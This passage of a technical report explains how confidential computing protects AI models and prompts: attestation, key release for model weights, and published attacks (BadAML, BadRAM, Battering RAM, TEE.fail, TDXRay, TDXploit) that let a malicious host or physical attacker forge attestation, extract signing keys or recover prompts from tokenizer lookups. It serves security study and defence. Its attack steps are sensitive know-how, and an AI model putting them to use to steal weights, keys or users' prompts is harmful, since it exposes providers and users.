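The verifier follows the certificate chain to the chip maker's root, checks that none of the certificates has been revoked and verifies the signature on the report. It then checks that the nonce is the one the client chose, that debugging is off, that the firmware versions meet the minimum and that the measurements match the expected values, which RFC 9334 calls reference values.

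Some of the information used to verify a server changes as researchers find flaws. Intel runs a service that supplies certificates, revocation lists and the security status of firmware versions, and it offers software for keeping local copies. According to Intel's *Infrastructure setup*, these copies expire 30 days after download. A verifier that refreshes them only when they expire could therefore accept a server for up to a month after Intel has revoked its certificate.

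The parties can exchange these messages in two ways. In Birkholz and colleagues' background-check model, the relying party receives the report and forwards it to the verifier. In the passport model, the attester gets a signed result from the verifier and shows it to relying parties. Reusing a result for several relying parties saves work, but the result may be out of date by the time one of them sees it. In either model, a service may be unable to start if the verifier is unreachable.

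### Releasing the key to a model

Attestation protects a model's weights only if access to them depends on the result. Birkholz and colleagues give protecting a machine-learning model as one of their main examples, in which a service releases the model, or the key to it, only after attestation. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a commercial version for a developer who licenses a model to a customer but does not want the customer to copy it.

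The start-up encrypts the weights and stores the encrypted file with the cloud company. It gives its key broker the decryption key and a policy that lists the accepted measurements. When the VM starts, it creates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one secret, and requests a report that includes the broker's nonce and a hash of the public key. If the report satisfies the policy, the broker encrypts the weights' decryption key with the VM's public key and sends it. The host relays the message but cannot read it, because the matching secret key exists only in the VM's protected memory. The VM then decrypts the weights there.

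In the toy example, the policy lists 67. The VM with the altered configuration file reports 81, so the broker sends no key and the operator cannot read the encrypted file. Editing the report would not help the operator, because it would invalidate the signature.

The broker cannot take the key back once a VM has it. If the start-up later learns of a flaw in the approved software, it can refuse new requests for the key, but VMs already running still hold the weights. The key-release policy also has to cover the GPU, which produces its own attestation report.

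### From a hash to source code

Nobody can tell from the hash alone whether the inference program keeps prompts. Someone has to connect the hash to source code that people can read, which is hard because compiling the same source twice often gives different results. A compiler translates source code into the binary file that the processor runs. That file may depend on the time of compilation, the name of a folder or the order in which the computer listed the files, and any difference in it changes the hash.

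A reproducible build removes these variations. The developer fixes the versions of the compiler and libraries, replaces timestamps with constants and sorts the inputs, so anyone who repeats the build gets the same file, bit for bit. An outsider can then download the source, build it and compare the hash with the one in the attestation report. If the source is secret, an auditor with access can do the same and publish the result, though customers then have to trust the auditor. Reproducibility lets people check that the source they examine produced the program that is running, but they may still overlook a flaw in it, or all use a compiler that inserts one.

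Customers who never rebuild the software themselves still benefit when others do, provided everyone receives the same version. But a provider could publish one version for auditors and run another for a single target. Transparency logs make this harder. The provider records the hash of every release in a public, append-only log, and the client's software rejects any server whose measurement is not in it. A special version for one customer would either fail this check or leave a permanent public entry.

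The log is a tree of hashes. Each entry has a hash, each pair of hashes has a joint hash, and so on up to a single root, which the log's operator signs. To show that an entry is present, the log supplies the neighbouring hashes on the path to the root, and the client recomputes the root from them. The number of hashes in this proof grows with the logarithm of the number of entries, so a log with about a million entries needs 20 hashes per proof. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries. Browsers use this method to detect false website certificates.

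A dishonest log operator could show one root to a targeted client and another to everyone else. Independent witnesses reduce this risk by signing the roots they see, and clients can require signatures from several of them. But a log only makes a malicious release visible, so somebody still has to read the entries and investigate any that have no matching source.

### Inputs that escape measurement

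A measurement covers only what the boot code hashes, and confidential VMs take in other data from the host. Takekoshi, Mori and colleagues showed in *BadAML* (2025) that a malicious host could use one of these inputs to run code inside Linux and Windows guests without changing their attestation. The attack uses ACPI, the standard interface through which an operating system learns what hardware it has. The host supplies a VM's ACPI tables during boot, and the tables can contain small programs, written in a bytecode called AML, that the guest's kernel runs. The kernel gives these programs access to all of the guest's memory, including the private pages that the hardware protects from the host.

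In this attack, the guest runs a program supplied by the attacker. The processor's protection works as designed but does not block the access, because it comes from the guest's own kernel. The attacker needs control of the host software but no physical access.

One fix is to measure the tables, as guest firmware on TDX already does. Corgea's *Contrast BadAML injection allows arbitrary code execution* reports that, for this reason, Contrast, a product that runs containers in confidential VMs, was vulnerable on AMD servers but not on TDX. Measurement does not stop the malicious code from running. It helps only if the verifier checks the register that holds the measurement and knows which values are safe, and these vary because legitimate tables depend on the number of processors, the amount of memory and the attached devices.

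*Reproducing and mitigating BadAML* (Meyer, 2026) explains why Contrast's developers decided against measuring the ACPI tables. Listing every acceptable table would make the policy too long to audit, and interpreting the tables at the verifier would make the verifier complicated. AMD recommends measuring or sanitising the tables, but Meyer found that the software AMD points to was not ready for production and that clouds did not generally offer it. Disabling ACPI would remove the danger, but the guest could no longer detect multiple processors or its devices.

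Contrast instead adopted a sandbox that Takekoshi and colleagues had proposed. It lets AML programs read and write only the shared pages, which the host can access anyway. In tests on 18 configurations from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, with Intel and AMD processors, the sandbox stopped the attack without disrupting legitimate AML code. Each memory access by AML became 14.7% slower on Linux and 75.8% slower on Windows, but these accesses are few and mostly occur at boot. In April 2026, Foing proposed a similar check for the standard Linux kernel in the patch *ACPI*. The sandbox seems the better fix because it protects the guest even when the verifier's policy is lax.

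Software that starts later can also go unmeasured. Cloud services often run programs in containers, packages that hold an application and its libraries, and start them long after the VM has booted. Confidential AI found that two groups of containers on one VM had identical attestations although they ran different programs. If the policy had checked only the launch measurement, either group could have obtained the other's keys. The company's key broker therefore also checks which container image is running and with which arguments. Contrast gives each group of containers its own VM.

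### After the launch

A correct launch measurement shows which program started, but it stays the same if an attacker later exploits a flaw in that program. *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023) describes a partial remedy that combines measured boot with Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture. The kernel continues to hash files as programs open or run them, and adds the hashes to a register in a TPM. The verifier can request new reports at intervals and compare the growing list of hashes with its policy.

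Repeated attestation detects a new program but not an attack that works entirely in the memory of an approved one. An attacker who controls the kernel can also stop it from recording new entries, though earlier ones remain. Nor does repeated attestation help if the hardware's protection has failed, because a host that uses an attack such as Fabricked can forge the later measurements too.

### Who runs the verifier

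Checking attestation reports takes expertise and constant maintenance. According to a 2026 draft standard in the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, it is unrealistic to expect every relying party to do it, and most customers pass the task to a specialist. Intel opened a verification service called Trust Authority in 2023, Nvidia runs one for its GPUs, and Microsoft offers Azure Attestation to its cloud customers. Independent companies such as Confidential AI include verification in their products, and organisations can also run open-source verifiers themselves.

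The choice of verifier determines whom the customer has to trust. A chip maker's service adds no new party, because the customer already relies on the chip maker for the hardware and the root certificate. A cloud company that verifies its own servers offers weaker assurance, because a malicious company or an intruder who controls its verifier could approve a machine that should fail the check. The customer therefore still has to trust the operator. An independent verifier avoids this conflict of interest but could itself be dishonest or compromised.

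Birkholz and colleagues suggest that the relying party can ask the verifier to attest first. The relying party then has to check that report itself, which may be possible for one fixed program even if it isn't for many changing servers. But this only moves the trust elsewhere. In the talk *If it's shared, it's vulnerable*, Nvidia engineer Kaiser (2026) describes how something outside each component checks it, until "the chain terminates in trust".

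A customer who runs the verifier still has to trust the chip maker and whoever supplies the reference values, but doesn't have to trust the operator's claims. The customer can also restrict which machines the verifier accepts. By default, a verifier accepts any genuine chip from a manufacturer, including one in an attacker's laboratory. Birkholz and colleagues describe an alternative in which the verifier stores the keys of particular machines and accepts only those, for example because they are on the organisation's own premises.

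## Memory encryption and attacks through physical access

An attacker who owns a genuine chip can reach the memory modules and the wires leading to them, which are the only part of a TEE outside the chip. TDX and SEV-SNP check page ownership inside the processor, so these checks do nothing against someone who taps the wires, where only encryption protects the data.

An engine in the memory controller encrypts data as it leaves the processor chip and decrypts it when it returns. The caches hold plaintext, because encrypting on every cache access would be far too slow. Intel and AMD both use AES, the standard block cipher, which turns each 16-byte block into another that looks random to anyone without the key.

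### AES-XTS

If the engine applied AES to each block separately, equal blocks would have equal ciphertexts everywhere in memory. A host could also copy an encrypted block to another address, where it would still decrypt correctly. The AES-XTS mode prevents both by including the address in the calculation. Intel (2022) notes that this mode typically serves block-based storage devices such as disks. Its formula is

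C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

AES-XTS encrypts each block as C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T, where P is the plaintext block, C is the ciphertext and E is encryption with AES. The operation ⊕ (XOR) compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The memory controller derives T, the tweak, by encrypting the block's physical address with a second key. To decrypt, it recomputes T from the address and reverses the steps. If a block is moved to another address, the controller computes the wrong T and the block decrypts to garbage. AMD uses AES-XEX, a closely related mode, with 128-bit keys on its Milan processors, and AES-XTS with 256-bit keys from the next generation, Genoa, onwards.

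A toy version with four-bit blocks shows what the formula leaves unprotected. T is 0110 at one address and 0011 at another, and the cipher turns 0110 into 1011, 1001 into 0100, and 0011 into 1000. A program writes 0000, 1111 and 0000 to the first address, then 0000 to the second.

| Write | P | T | P ⊕ T | E(P ⊕ T) | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First address, zeros | 0000 | 0110 | 0110 | 1011 | 1101 |
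| First address, ones | 1111 | 0110 | 1001 | 0100 | 0010 |
| First address, zeros | 0000 | 0110 | 0110 | 1011 | 1101 |
| Second address, zeros | 0000 | 0011 | 0011 | 1000 | 1011 |

The first and third ciphertexts match because the encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same value written to the same address with the same key produces the same ciphertext. An observer without the key can therefore tell that the program has restored the earlier value, and an observer who knows that the first write was zeros also knows that the third was.

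With enough known writes, the observer can compile a dictionary that matches plaintexts to ciphertexts for that address. Intel notes that each 64-byte line of memory consists of four blocks, each with its own dictionary. How much this reveals depends on how many values a block can take. If a block contains one unknown yes-or-no answer and is otherwise constant, the dictionary needs only two entries. A random 128-bit key has 2<sup>128</sup> possible values, too many to list, but a program that computes with the key often writes intermediate values with only a few possibilities.

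### What server TEEs gave up

SGX on personal computers did not have this weakness. Its memory encryption engine kept a counter for each line of protected memory and increased it with every write. The counter was part of the tweak, so writing the same data twice produced different ciphertexts. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, credits this changing tweak with protecting the older SGX from the kind of attack that later worked on servers.

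The engine also had to protect the counters, because an attacker could otherwise restore an old counter together with the old data. It arranged them in a tree where each group of counters had a cryptographic checksum that depended on a counter one level up, and the topmost counters stayed on the chip. To replay one line of memory, an attacker would also have had to replay every counter above it, including the one on the chip.

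Johnson and colleagues, writing for Intel in 2021, explain that the company dropped the tree on servers because developers had begun to put whole applications into enclaves, which needed much more protected memory. Each additional level of the tree multiplies the protected memory by eight, but the tree itself takes up memory, and fetching its counters uses bandwidth. Chuang, Seto and colleagues report in *TEE.fail* that protected memory grew from 512 MB to 1 TB. This 2,048-fold increase would have required four more levels, and a read with no counters cached would have had to fetch one from each level. Without the tree, the only remaining overhead was a small encryption delay on each access.

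Intel replaced some of the integrity tree's protection against software attacks. The main remaining danger was aliasing, in which two addresses refer to the same memory cells, so software can bypass the checks on one address by using the other. Intel's design marks each SGX memory line in the spare bits that server memory has for error correction. If ordinary software reads a marked line, it gets a fixed value, and if an enclave reads a line that ordinary software has written, the processor disables SGX. Firmware also checks for aliases within the protected area at start-up.

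Intel did not replace the protection against an attacker with access to the memory bus, the wires between processor and memory. Some newer Xeon processors have an optional integrity mode that stores a 28-bit keyed checksum with each line of memory. The checksum covers the ciphertext and the tweak, so the processor can detect a line that someone has altered or moved. But an old line with its old checksum still passes the check, because no counter records which version is the latest. The checksum also takes space from the error-correcting code, which makes the memory less reliable.

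| Against an attacker on the memory bus | SGX on PCs | Server SGX and TDX | The same with integrity mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading data | Protected | Protected only if the attacker sees each ciphertext once | Protected only if the attacker sees each ciphertext once |
| Altering data | Protected | Not protected | Partly protected |
| Replaying old data | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |

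AMD's SEV never had a tree of this kind. The reverse map table in SEV-SNP records each page's owner but not its expected contents.

### Reading ciphertexts from the host

To exploit the repetition, an attacker has to see the ciphertexts at one address many times. On AMD's processors, the hypervisor could read them without physical access. CipherLeaks, published in 2021, used this access to target the guest's registers, which the processor encrypts and stores at a fixed place in memory whenever the guest stops running. By comparing the ciphertexts from one stop to the next, the researchers recovered private keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library.

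OpenSSL's code was constant-time, the defence AMD recommends against cache attacks. Such code takes the same steps and uses the same addresses whatever the secret is, but the values it writes still depend on the secret. One common step swaps two numbers if the next bit of the key is 1 and otherwise writes both back unchanged. The ciphertexts change for a 1 and stay the same for a 0, so anyone who can see them can read off the key.

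HyperTheft (2024) used ciphertexts to recover the weights of neural networks running inside a TEE. A network's intermediate results depend on its weights, and inference programs tend to write those results to the same buffers repeatedly. A cloud company's hypervisor could therefore threaten the secrecy of a model's weights in a confidential VM on an AMD processor, even if the company never got the encryption key. *Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) described a chosen-plaintext attack on SEV-SNP, in which the attacker gets the system to encrypt values of the attacker's choice and compares the results with the victim's ciphertexts.

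AMD responded with ciphertext hiding, which blocks these reads. A customer can require it in the VM's launch policy and confirm in the attestation report that it is on. The leak remains if the processor is too old to support the feature or the operator has not enabled it. TDX already blocked such reads. Neither measure changes the encryption, so repeating ciphertexts still travel to the memory modules.

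### From Membuster to Battering RAM

*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) describes Membuster, an attack that records traffic on the memory bus. SGX encrypted the data on the bus but not the addresses, and the addresses alone revealed much of what a program was doing. A spell checker, for example, looks up each word at a different place in its dictionary, so the order of the lookups reveals the text. The researchers extracted confidential data from the spell checker Hunspell and from Memcached, a program that keeps frequently used data in memory.

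A memory access appears on the bus only if the data is not already in the caches. Lee and colleagues therefore increased the number of cache misses at the addresses of interest, without causing interference that the victim could detect. A single run of the program leaked most of the sensitive data. Counters and integrity trees do not help against this attack because they protect the contents of memory, not the addresses. The only defence the team saw on existing hardware was to write programs whose memory accesses do not depend on secret data.

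Chuang and colleagues trace a figure of about $170,000 for bus equipment to this work. Some services that relied on TEEs argued that physical attacks required such expensive equipment and a carefully controlled laboratory. *BadRAM*, by De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues, undermined that argument in December 2024 with an attack that cost about $10.

BadRAM targets a small chip on each memory module that stores the module's memory size, which the processor reads at start-up. SecurityWeek describes a rogue module whose chip holds a false size. The processor then uses addresses that have no memory of their own and are aliases of real ones. SEV-SNP's ownership table may list one address as the guest's and its alias as the host's, although both lead to the same memory cells. The host can then save the guest's ciphertext through the alias and restore it later. The old ciphertext still decrypts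 correctly because its address and key have not changed.

The BadRAM attack broke SEV-SNP's attestation. The attacker needs access to the memory module only once, perhaps before installation, and does the rest in software. Shen and Qin add that some attacks on the memory system need only software. Server SGX and TDX already checked for aliases and stored the ownership marks in the error-correction bits. AMD added an alias check at start-up, and its attestation reports now show whether the server completed it.

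Battering RAM (2025) got past such checks because its alias did not exist at start-up. The team, which included several of the BadRAM researchers, built an interposer for DDR4, the previous generation of server memory. According to KU Leuven, it cost less than 50 euros. The device passed signals through unchanged while the server booted and redirected them later. Against server SGX, it let the attacker read and write protected memory at will. All enclaves on such a server share one encryption key, so ciphertext recorded from a victim still decrypts if the attacker's own enclave later occupies the same address. On SEV-SNP, each VM has its own key, but AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* acknowledges that a privileged attacker with access to the motherboard could compromise the confidentiality and integrity of guests.

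WireTap, published at about the same time by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observed memory traffic. Its DDR4 interposer recorded ciphertexts that had few possible plaintexts, and the researchers used them to build a dictionary matching ciphertexts to plaintexts. Intel acknowledges that both WireTap and Battering RAM can expose SGX attestation keys. Both attacks applied to Intel's third-generation Xeon servers, so for a few weeks owners of newer DDR5 machines had some reason to think their machines were safe.

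In 2026 Henes, Bowden and colleagues applied aliasing to TrustZone, Arm's older TEE technology, in *DisARMed*. Their attacker, running only an ordinary program without control of the operating system's kernel, compromised both the Linux kernel and TrustZone.

### How TEE.fail extracted Intel's key

In October 2025 the WireTap researchers and colleagues published TEE.fail, the first interposer attack on DDR5 server memory. They built the equipment for less than $1,000 from second-hand parts, including an outdated logic analyser (a device that records electrical signals), using tweezers and simple soldering irons. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as affected.

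The interposer could observe only one memory channel, and Intel requires at least eight memory modules for SGX and TDX, which gives 16 channels. The attacker therefore had to control the operating system's kernel, which decides where data goes in memory. A technician who can only plug in a device lacks this control. The team used it to place the data of interest on the observed channel, flush the caches so that accesses reached the bus, and pace the enclave so that the recordings matched its steps.

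The team's main target was Intel's provisioning certification key, which certifies the attestation keys of both SGX and TDX. An Intel enclave holds this key and signs with it using ECDSA, a standard signature method. For each signature, the enclave chooses a new secret number, *k*, and multiplies a public point on an elliptic curve by it. To save time, the enclave first fills a table with small multiples of the point, then works through *k* a few bits at a time and fetches the entry for each group. If it takes four bits at a time, the table has 16 entries, and the enclave fetches entry 11 for the bits 1011. The order in which it fetches the entries reveals *k*, even though the entries are not secret.

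Chuang and colleagues built a dictionary of the ciphertexts for the table's entries, then recorded the bus traffic during one signing operation. They used the dictionary to identify each entry the program fetched, and each match gave them a few more bits of *k*. At four bits per match, recovering a 256-bit *k* would take 64 matches. Random memory encryption would have prevented this, because an entry's ciphertext during signing would have differed from the one in the dictionary.

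Once *k* is known, the private key follows from ordinary algebra. An ECDSA signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*, where

*s* = (*h* + *r* · *d*) / *k*  mod *n*

Here *h* is the hash of the signed message, *d* the private key and *n* a fixed public number. "Mod *n*" means that only the remainder after division by *n* counts. Solving for the key gives

*d* = (*s* · *k* − *h*) / *r*  mod *n*

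If *n* = 23, *h* = 4, *r* = 9 and *s* = 18, and the recording has revealed that *k* = 5, then *s* · *k* − *h* is 86, which leaves 17 after division by 23. The private key is 7, because 9 · 7 = 63 also leaves 17. The calculation uses values from a single signature, so one signature was enough to recover the key. Real keys have 256 bits, but the calculation is the same and takes a computer almost no time.

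### Why forged reports pass

The key came from a server that Intel's verification software rated "UpToDate", the highest status, meaning it had every available security update. The researchers used the key to certify their own attestation key, outside any enclave, and signed reports with whatever measurements they chose. They could do this on any computer, including one with no TEE.

Such a report passes verification. Every signature in the chain is valid, the nonce is fresh because the attacker signs each report on request, and the firmware versions are current because the certificate belongs to a fully updated server. Verification relies on only a genuine enclave being able to use the provisioning certification key, which is no longer true once the key is stolen.

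The harm therefore extends beyond the server that the attacker opened. Even if the start-up in the earlier example rented well-guarded machines from an honest cloud company, its key broker would also release the weights to a forged machine elsewhere if its policy accepted any genuine Intel processor. Using a forged machine is probably an easier way to steal a model's weights than reading them off the bus, where an observer with one channel sees a sixteenth of the traffic in encrypted form. Intel can revoke a stolen key once it learns which one was stolen. Sakurai notes that revocation through the chip maker begins with a report to the company and may then take time.

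Chuang and colleagues tested the stolen key on live services. BuilderNet uses TDX to assemble blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain and handles millions of dollars a month. It promises users that the operators of its machines cannot see pending transactions. With forged reports, a malicious operator could, without being detected, extract the service's configuration secrets and front-run users, which means placing a trade ahead of one about to move the price. The team also passed Nvidia's GPU attestation with a report borrowed from another computer.

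The researchers attacked Secret Network, a blockchain whose contracts keep their data confidential, and deliberately did not use the stolen Intel key. All the network's validators (the computers that process transactions) share one master key, which they store in SGX enclaves. The team used the interposer to extract one node's private key from the network's own enclave, then used that key to obtain the master key, which exposed the data of every contract. A better-protected Intel signing enclave would not have prevented this attack, because any enclave that computes with a key on such a server is vulnerable to the same method.

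### The result against AMD

The team also tested SEV-SNP on a Zen 5 processor with ciphertext hiding, which made no difference because the interposer takes the ciphertexts from the wires. Constant-time code again did not help, and they extracted signing keys from OpenSSL inside a confidential VM.

The result against AMD is narrower than the one against Intel. The researchers extracted a key that belonged to the guest's software, not the key that AMD's security co-processor uses to sign attestation reports. An attacker with a TEE.fail interposer on an AMD server could therefore impersonate a web service whose signing key the VM holds, but the experiment does not show that the attacker could forge AMD's reports. Sakurai attributes the forgery on SGX and TDX to the attestation key being in main memory. Battering RAM and BadRAM threaten SEV-SNP more directly, since they let an attacker restore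 old memory contents.

### The vendors' replies

After both Battering RAM and TEE.fail, Intel and AMD continued to treat physical attacks as out of scope, and AMD planned no fix for either. On Intel's servers, all three 2025 attacks exploit weaknesses that Johnson and colleagues had acknowledged in 2021.

Apart from the question of scope, deterministic encryption is hard to fix because it is part of the circuit. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption engine of existing processors. AMD, by contrast, could respond to BadRAM because firmware can check for a false memory size at start-up.

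TEE.fail reports no known use of its attack in the wild. This is only mildly reassuring because an attack would be hard to detect. A listening device changes nothing in memory, and the operator, who is best placed to install one, would also be the one who had to disclose it. The verifier also can't tell a forged attestation report from a real one.

### What would help

A complete fix would combine encryption that changes with every write, a checksum and protection against replay. Intel already does this on the same servers for SGX data sent over the link between two processors, which encrypt the data with a counter and check its integrity and freshness. This adds little overhead because both ends of the link can keep a counter. A memory module only stores what it receives, so the processor has to track the latest version of every line itself. That again requires the tree of counters, which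 uses memory and bandwidth.

De Meulemeester and colleagues describe stronger cryptography as a principled countermeasure, but say that Intel, AMD and Arm have all abandoned it. They also suggest building the memory into the processor package, where an interposer cannot easily reach it, but this limits the amount of memory and fixes it when the chip is made. Chuang and colleagues say that encryption that is both scalable and non-deterministic needs further research.

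Intel's integrity mode is a partial remedy already available on fifth-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores. Intel recommends it against aliasing attacks such as Battering RAM. It does not stop an observer from compiling a dictionary, so it does not prevent WireTap or TEE.fail. It also does not stop replay, and the security company Fortanix has separately reported a potential attack that uses a replay-capable interposer.

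Programmers can also hide repetition themselves by mixing a new random value into a block on every write. Intel warns that adding randomness only once just enlarges the attacker's dictionary. Storing the random values takes extra memory, and programmers have to find every place where the program writes a sensitive value. This is feasible for a signing routine but much less feasible for an inference server, which constantly rewrites intermediate results that depend on the prompt and the weights.

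A hardware fix does not seem close, and in September 2026 Sakurai judged it unrealistic to wait for one. Until then, protection has to come from locks, guards and control over who handles the machines. After TEE.fail, several blockchain services began to check that a server is in a known data centre, or to accept only processors on an approved list. Such a list also limits how an attacker can use a stolen Intel key, because the key's certificate identifies the machine it came from, and a verifier can reject any machine not on the list.

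## Leaks through caches, timing and traffic

A malicious host can learn a great deal about a confidential VM without touching the memory modules, because the VM shares the processor's caches with the host and other tenants. Encryption hides what is in memory but not which addresses a program accesses.

A cache holds data in lines of 64 bytes, and reading a line from it is many times faster than fetching the line from main memory. Each address can go to only one small group of places in the cache, called a set. Prime+Probe, the best-known cache attack, targets one set at a time. The attacker fills the set and later times its own accesses to it.

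Suppose a hospital's program looks up treatment advice in a table that gives each disease its own 64-byte cache line. Anyone outside the VM who can tell which line the program loads can identify the disease, even if they can't read the advice.

### Page faults

Page faults, the exceptions a processor raises when a program touches an unavailable page, also give the host a coarser signal. In 2015 researchers showed that a malicious operating system could withdraw an SGX enclave's access to its pages and record the resulting faults to learn which pages the program used and in what order.

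This channel remains open in TDX, even though TDX moves the second set of page tables out of the hypervisor's reach. The TDX module gives the host commands to block and unblock ranges of the guest's memory, which the host needs for reclaiming memory and migrating VMs. If the guest touches a blocked page, the guest stops and the host receives the page's address. *Closing the Intel TDX Page Fault Side Channel* argues that these commands leave TDX almost as exposed to this channel as SGX was in 2015.

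The time between two faults can also reveal secrets. *T-time attack analysis*, from the Ethereum software company Flashbots, describes an attack in which a malicious host measures how long a TDX guest spends on critical pages of code. The researchers demonstrated it on vulnerable software libraries, and the maintainers issued fixes. Flashbots planned to audit the code in its own TEEs for steps whose duration depends on a secret.

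### TDXRay

TDXRay, which Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, combines page faults with new cache signals. The attacker is a cloud operator or intruder who controls the host's kernel and hypervisor. The team tested three generations of Xeon processors (Sapphire Rapids, Emerald Rapids and Granite Rapids), and all leaked.

When the host reads a guest's page using the host's own key identifier, it gets a fixed value instead of the data. Hornetz and colleagues found that how long this read takes still depends on what the guest has done. On a Granite Rapids processor, it took about 350 cycles if the guest had not used the cache line, at least 150 more if the guest had read it, and longer still if the guest had written to it. This method can test a single cache line, whereas Prime+Probe cannot distinguish between two addresses in the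 same cache set. The team also found two signals that need no timer. One relies on the processor's support for memory transactions, and the other on an instruction that puts a core to sleep until a chosen address is accessed.

The host uses page faults to decide when to check the cache, which narrows each access from a 4 KiB page to one of its 64 lines. The team first tried the method on an old, table-based version of AES that researchers use as a benchmark. With the best signals, all 1,000 runs revealed the expected part of the first key byte after 100 encryptions for each value of the input byte.

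### Reading prompts from the tokenizer

A tokenizer splits a prompt into tokens and looks up each token's number in a vocabulary. The vocabulary is usually a hash map, which uses a hash of the token's text to choose one of several thousand short lists and then searches that list. In the researchers' example, "Hello" is in list 2,813, where the tokenizer reads the entry for "PAINT", then the entry for "Hello", and stops. Someone who observes these reads and knows where the entries are in memory can therefore identify the word.

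Tokenizers usually run on the CPU, even when the model runs on a GPU, so encrypting the GPU's memory and links does not hide the tokenizer's lookups. Hornetz and colleagues inferred this from how inference software works. In their own tests, both the tokenizer and the model ran on the CPU.

One attack targeted llama.cpp, an open-source inference program, in a TDX guest with one virtual processor. The host first had to find the vocabulary in the guest's memory by sending its own prompts and watching which pages the guest used. This took about six hours for Llama 3.2, whose 128,256 tokens filled 2,175 pages, but the result remained valid until the program restarted. Once the host had found the vocabulary, it needed to observe each user's prompt only once.

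The tokenizer also looks up many fragments that do not end up in the final list of tokens, so the raw trace contains the prompt along with a lot of debris. The researchers asked a small commercial model, GPT-5 nano, to isolate the prompt. They then scored each result as

similarity = 1 − *d* / *L*

where *d* is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, and *L* is the length of the longer text. A 60-character prompt with three wrong characters scores 95%.

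| 500 one-sentence questions, one trace each | Llama 3.2 (1B) | Gemma 3 (1B) |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Recovered perfectly | 287 | 316 |
| Similarity below 50% | 26 | 14 |

In a second test, the prompts were 500 invented customer profiles. The raw trace contained the complete credit card details in 79.2% of cases for Llama 3.2 and 93.6% for Gemma 3. Tokenizing a question under observation took an average of 62 milliseconds for Llama 3.2 and 346 milliseconds for Gemma 3, which few users would notice.

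These figures assume that the host has already located the vocabulary and that the vocabulary is public. It usually is, because companies tend to fine-tune well-known open models and keep their tokenizers. A busy server that tokenizes several prompts at once would probably produce noisier traces, but the team did not test one.

TDXRay, as demonstrated, requires control of the host, because another tenant cannot block the victim's pages. Some accounts describe the attacker incorrectly, including Kaiser's slides for the June 2026 talk, which attribute the attack to "a co-tenant on the same socket".

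Intel and AMD left the fix to software developers, as they have with other side channels. The four signals are specific to Intel, but other researchers have traced page faults and cache use on AMD's SEV. To follow the companies' advice, developers of an inference server would have to replace the tokenizer's hash map.

### An oblivious tokenizer

Hornetz and colleagues built such a replacement from a data-oblivious map, a table whose access pattern does not reveal what the program looks up. The simplest version reads every entry on every lookup. Practical versions read a small, fixed amount of data and keep moving the entries to random places. The messaging service Signal already uses this kind of map to find a user's contacts without learning who they are.

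The oblivious map took between 52 and 369 times as long per token as an ordinary hash map. An ordinary lookup takes a small fraction of a microsecond, so an oblivious one still takes only microseconds. At 10 microseconds per token, a 1,000-token prompt would need 10 milliseconds, which is short compared with the time the model takes to answer. The researchers think very long prompts would need a more efficient design.

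The map also needs entries of a fixed size. The longest token in the Llama 3.2 vocabulary is 128 bytes long. A limit of 32 bytes would exclude 3,976 tokens, which made up only 0.0018% of the tokens in a large collection of Wikipedia articles. A limit of 8 bytes would exclude about 10% of the tokens in that collection.

The overhead seems acceptable for a service that promises to keep prompts from its operator. However, the benchmark measured only the map, on a desktop processor, not a complete server inside TDX. Even with an oblivious tokenizer, any other server code that uses parts of the prompt to choose a memory address can still leak them.

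The researchers propose other defences that they did not test. Software in the guest could watch for unusual numbers of page faults and cache misses. Intel could let customers switch off the blocking commands for VMs that never migrate. It could also change the caches so that the host's reads no longer collide with the guest's data, but this would require new processors.

### Single-stepping and performance counters

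Cache measurements become more precise if the host can single-step the guest, interrupting it after every instruction. Intel designed TDX to prevent this. When the TDX module suspects single-stepping, it lets the guest run a random number of further instructions before the host regains control. Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues showed in *TDXploit* (2025) that an attacker could predict this number. The random number generator keeps its state per processor core, so a malicious host can run its own confidential VM on the same core, work out the state and use it to time its interrupts of the victim.

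The attack advanced TDX guests by exactly one instruction with over 99.99% accuracy, higher than Hornetz and colleagues achieved without Intel's defence. Each step took 3.7 milliseconds, so stepping through a million instructions would take about an hour. They note that a simple time limit in the guest would expose such a delay, and that Intel has announced plans to fix the flaw.

Rauscher and colleagues also found that the host could detect a guest's use of any memory line by timing an instruction that removes the line from the caches. With this timing alone, they recovered an AES key from 8,986 encryptions. When they combined it with single-stepping, they needed only one run to extract the secret used to generate one-time login codes.

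Another attack on TDX in June 2026 used performance counters, which are registers that count processor events such as cache misses. Intel disables them when a guest starts to run. But on Emerald Rapids, eight counters record events from both programs sharing a core under simultaneous multithreading, so the host could monitor the guest from the core's other thread. The attack recovered an RSA-2048 private key with less than one wrong bit on average.

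The attack also read guest memory at 52.6 bits per second. It used a counter that includes discarded work from speculative execution, in which the processor runs instructions before determining whether the program needs them. At this rate, reading a 256-bit key would take about five seconds and reading a gigabyte of model weights nearly five years, so the attack mainly threatens the keys that protect a model.

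### Recovering the answer

The server must also turn the model's output tokens back into text, which it does on the CPU by looking up each token in a table. In *Detokenization Leaks*, Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026) recovered answers from these lookups outside a TEE. The attacking program had no special rights and ran on the same laptop or desktop as the model.

The spy monitored the library code that both programs share in memory to detect when a lookup happened, then used Prime+Probe to see which cache sets the lookup touched. Many tokens leave similar traces, so one trace rarely identifies a token. The team sorted the tokens into 64 groups and trained a language model to turn a sequence of groups into likely text, using the context to infer each token.

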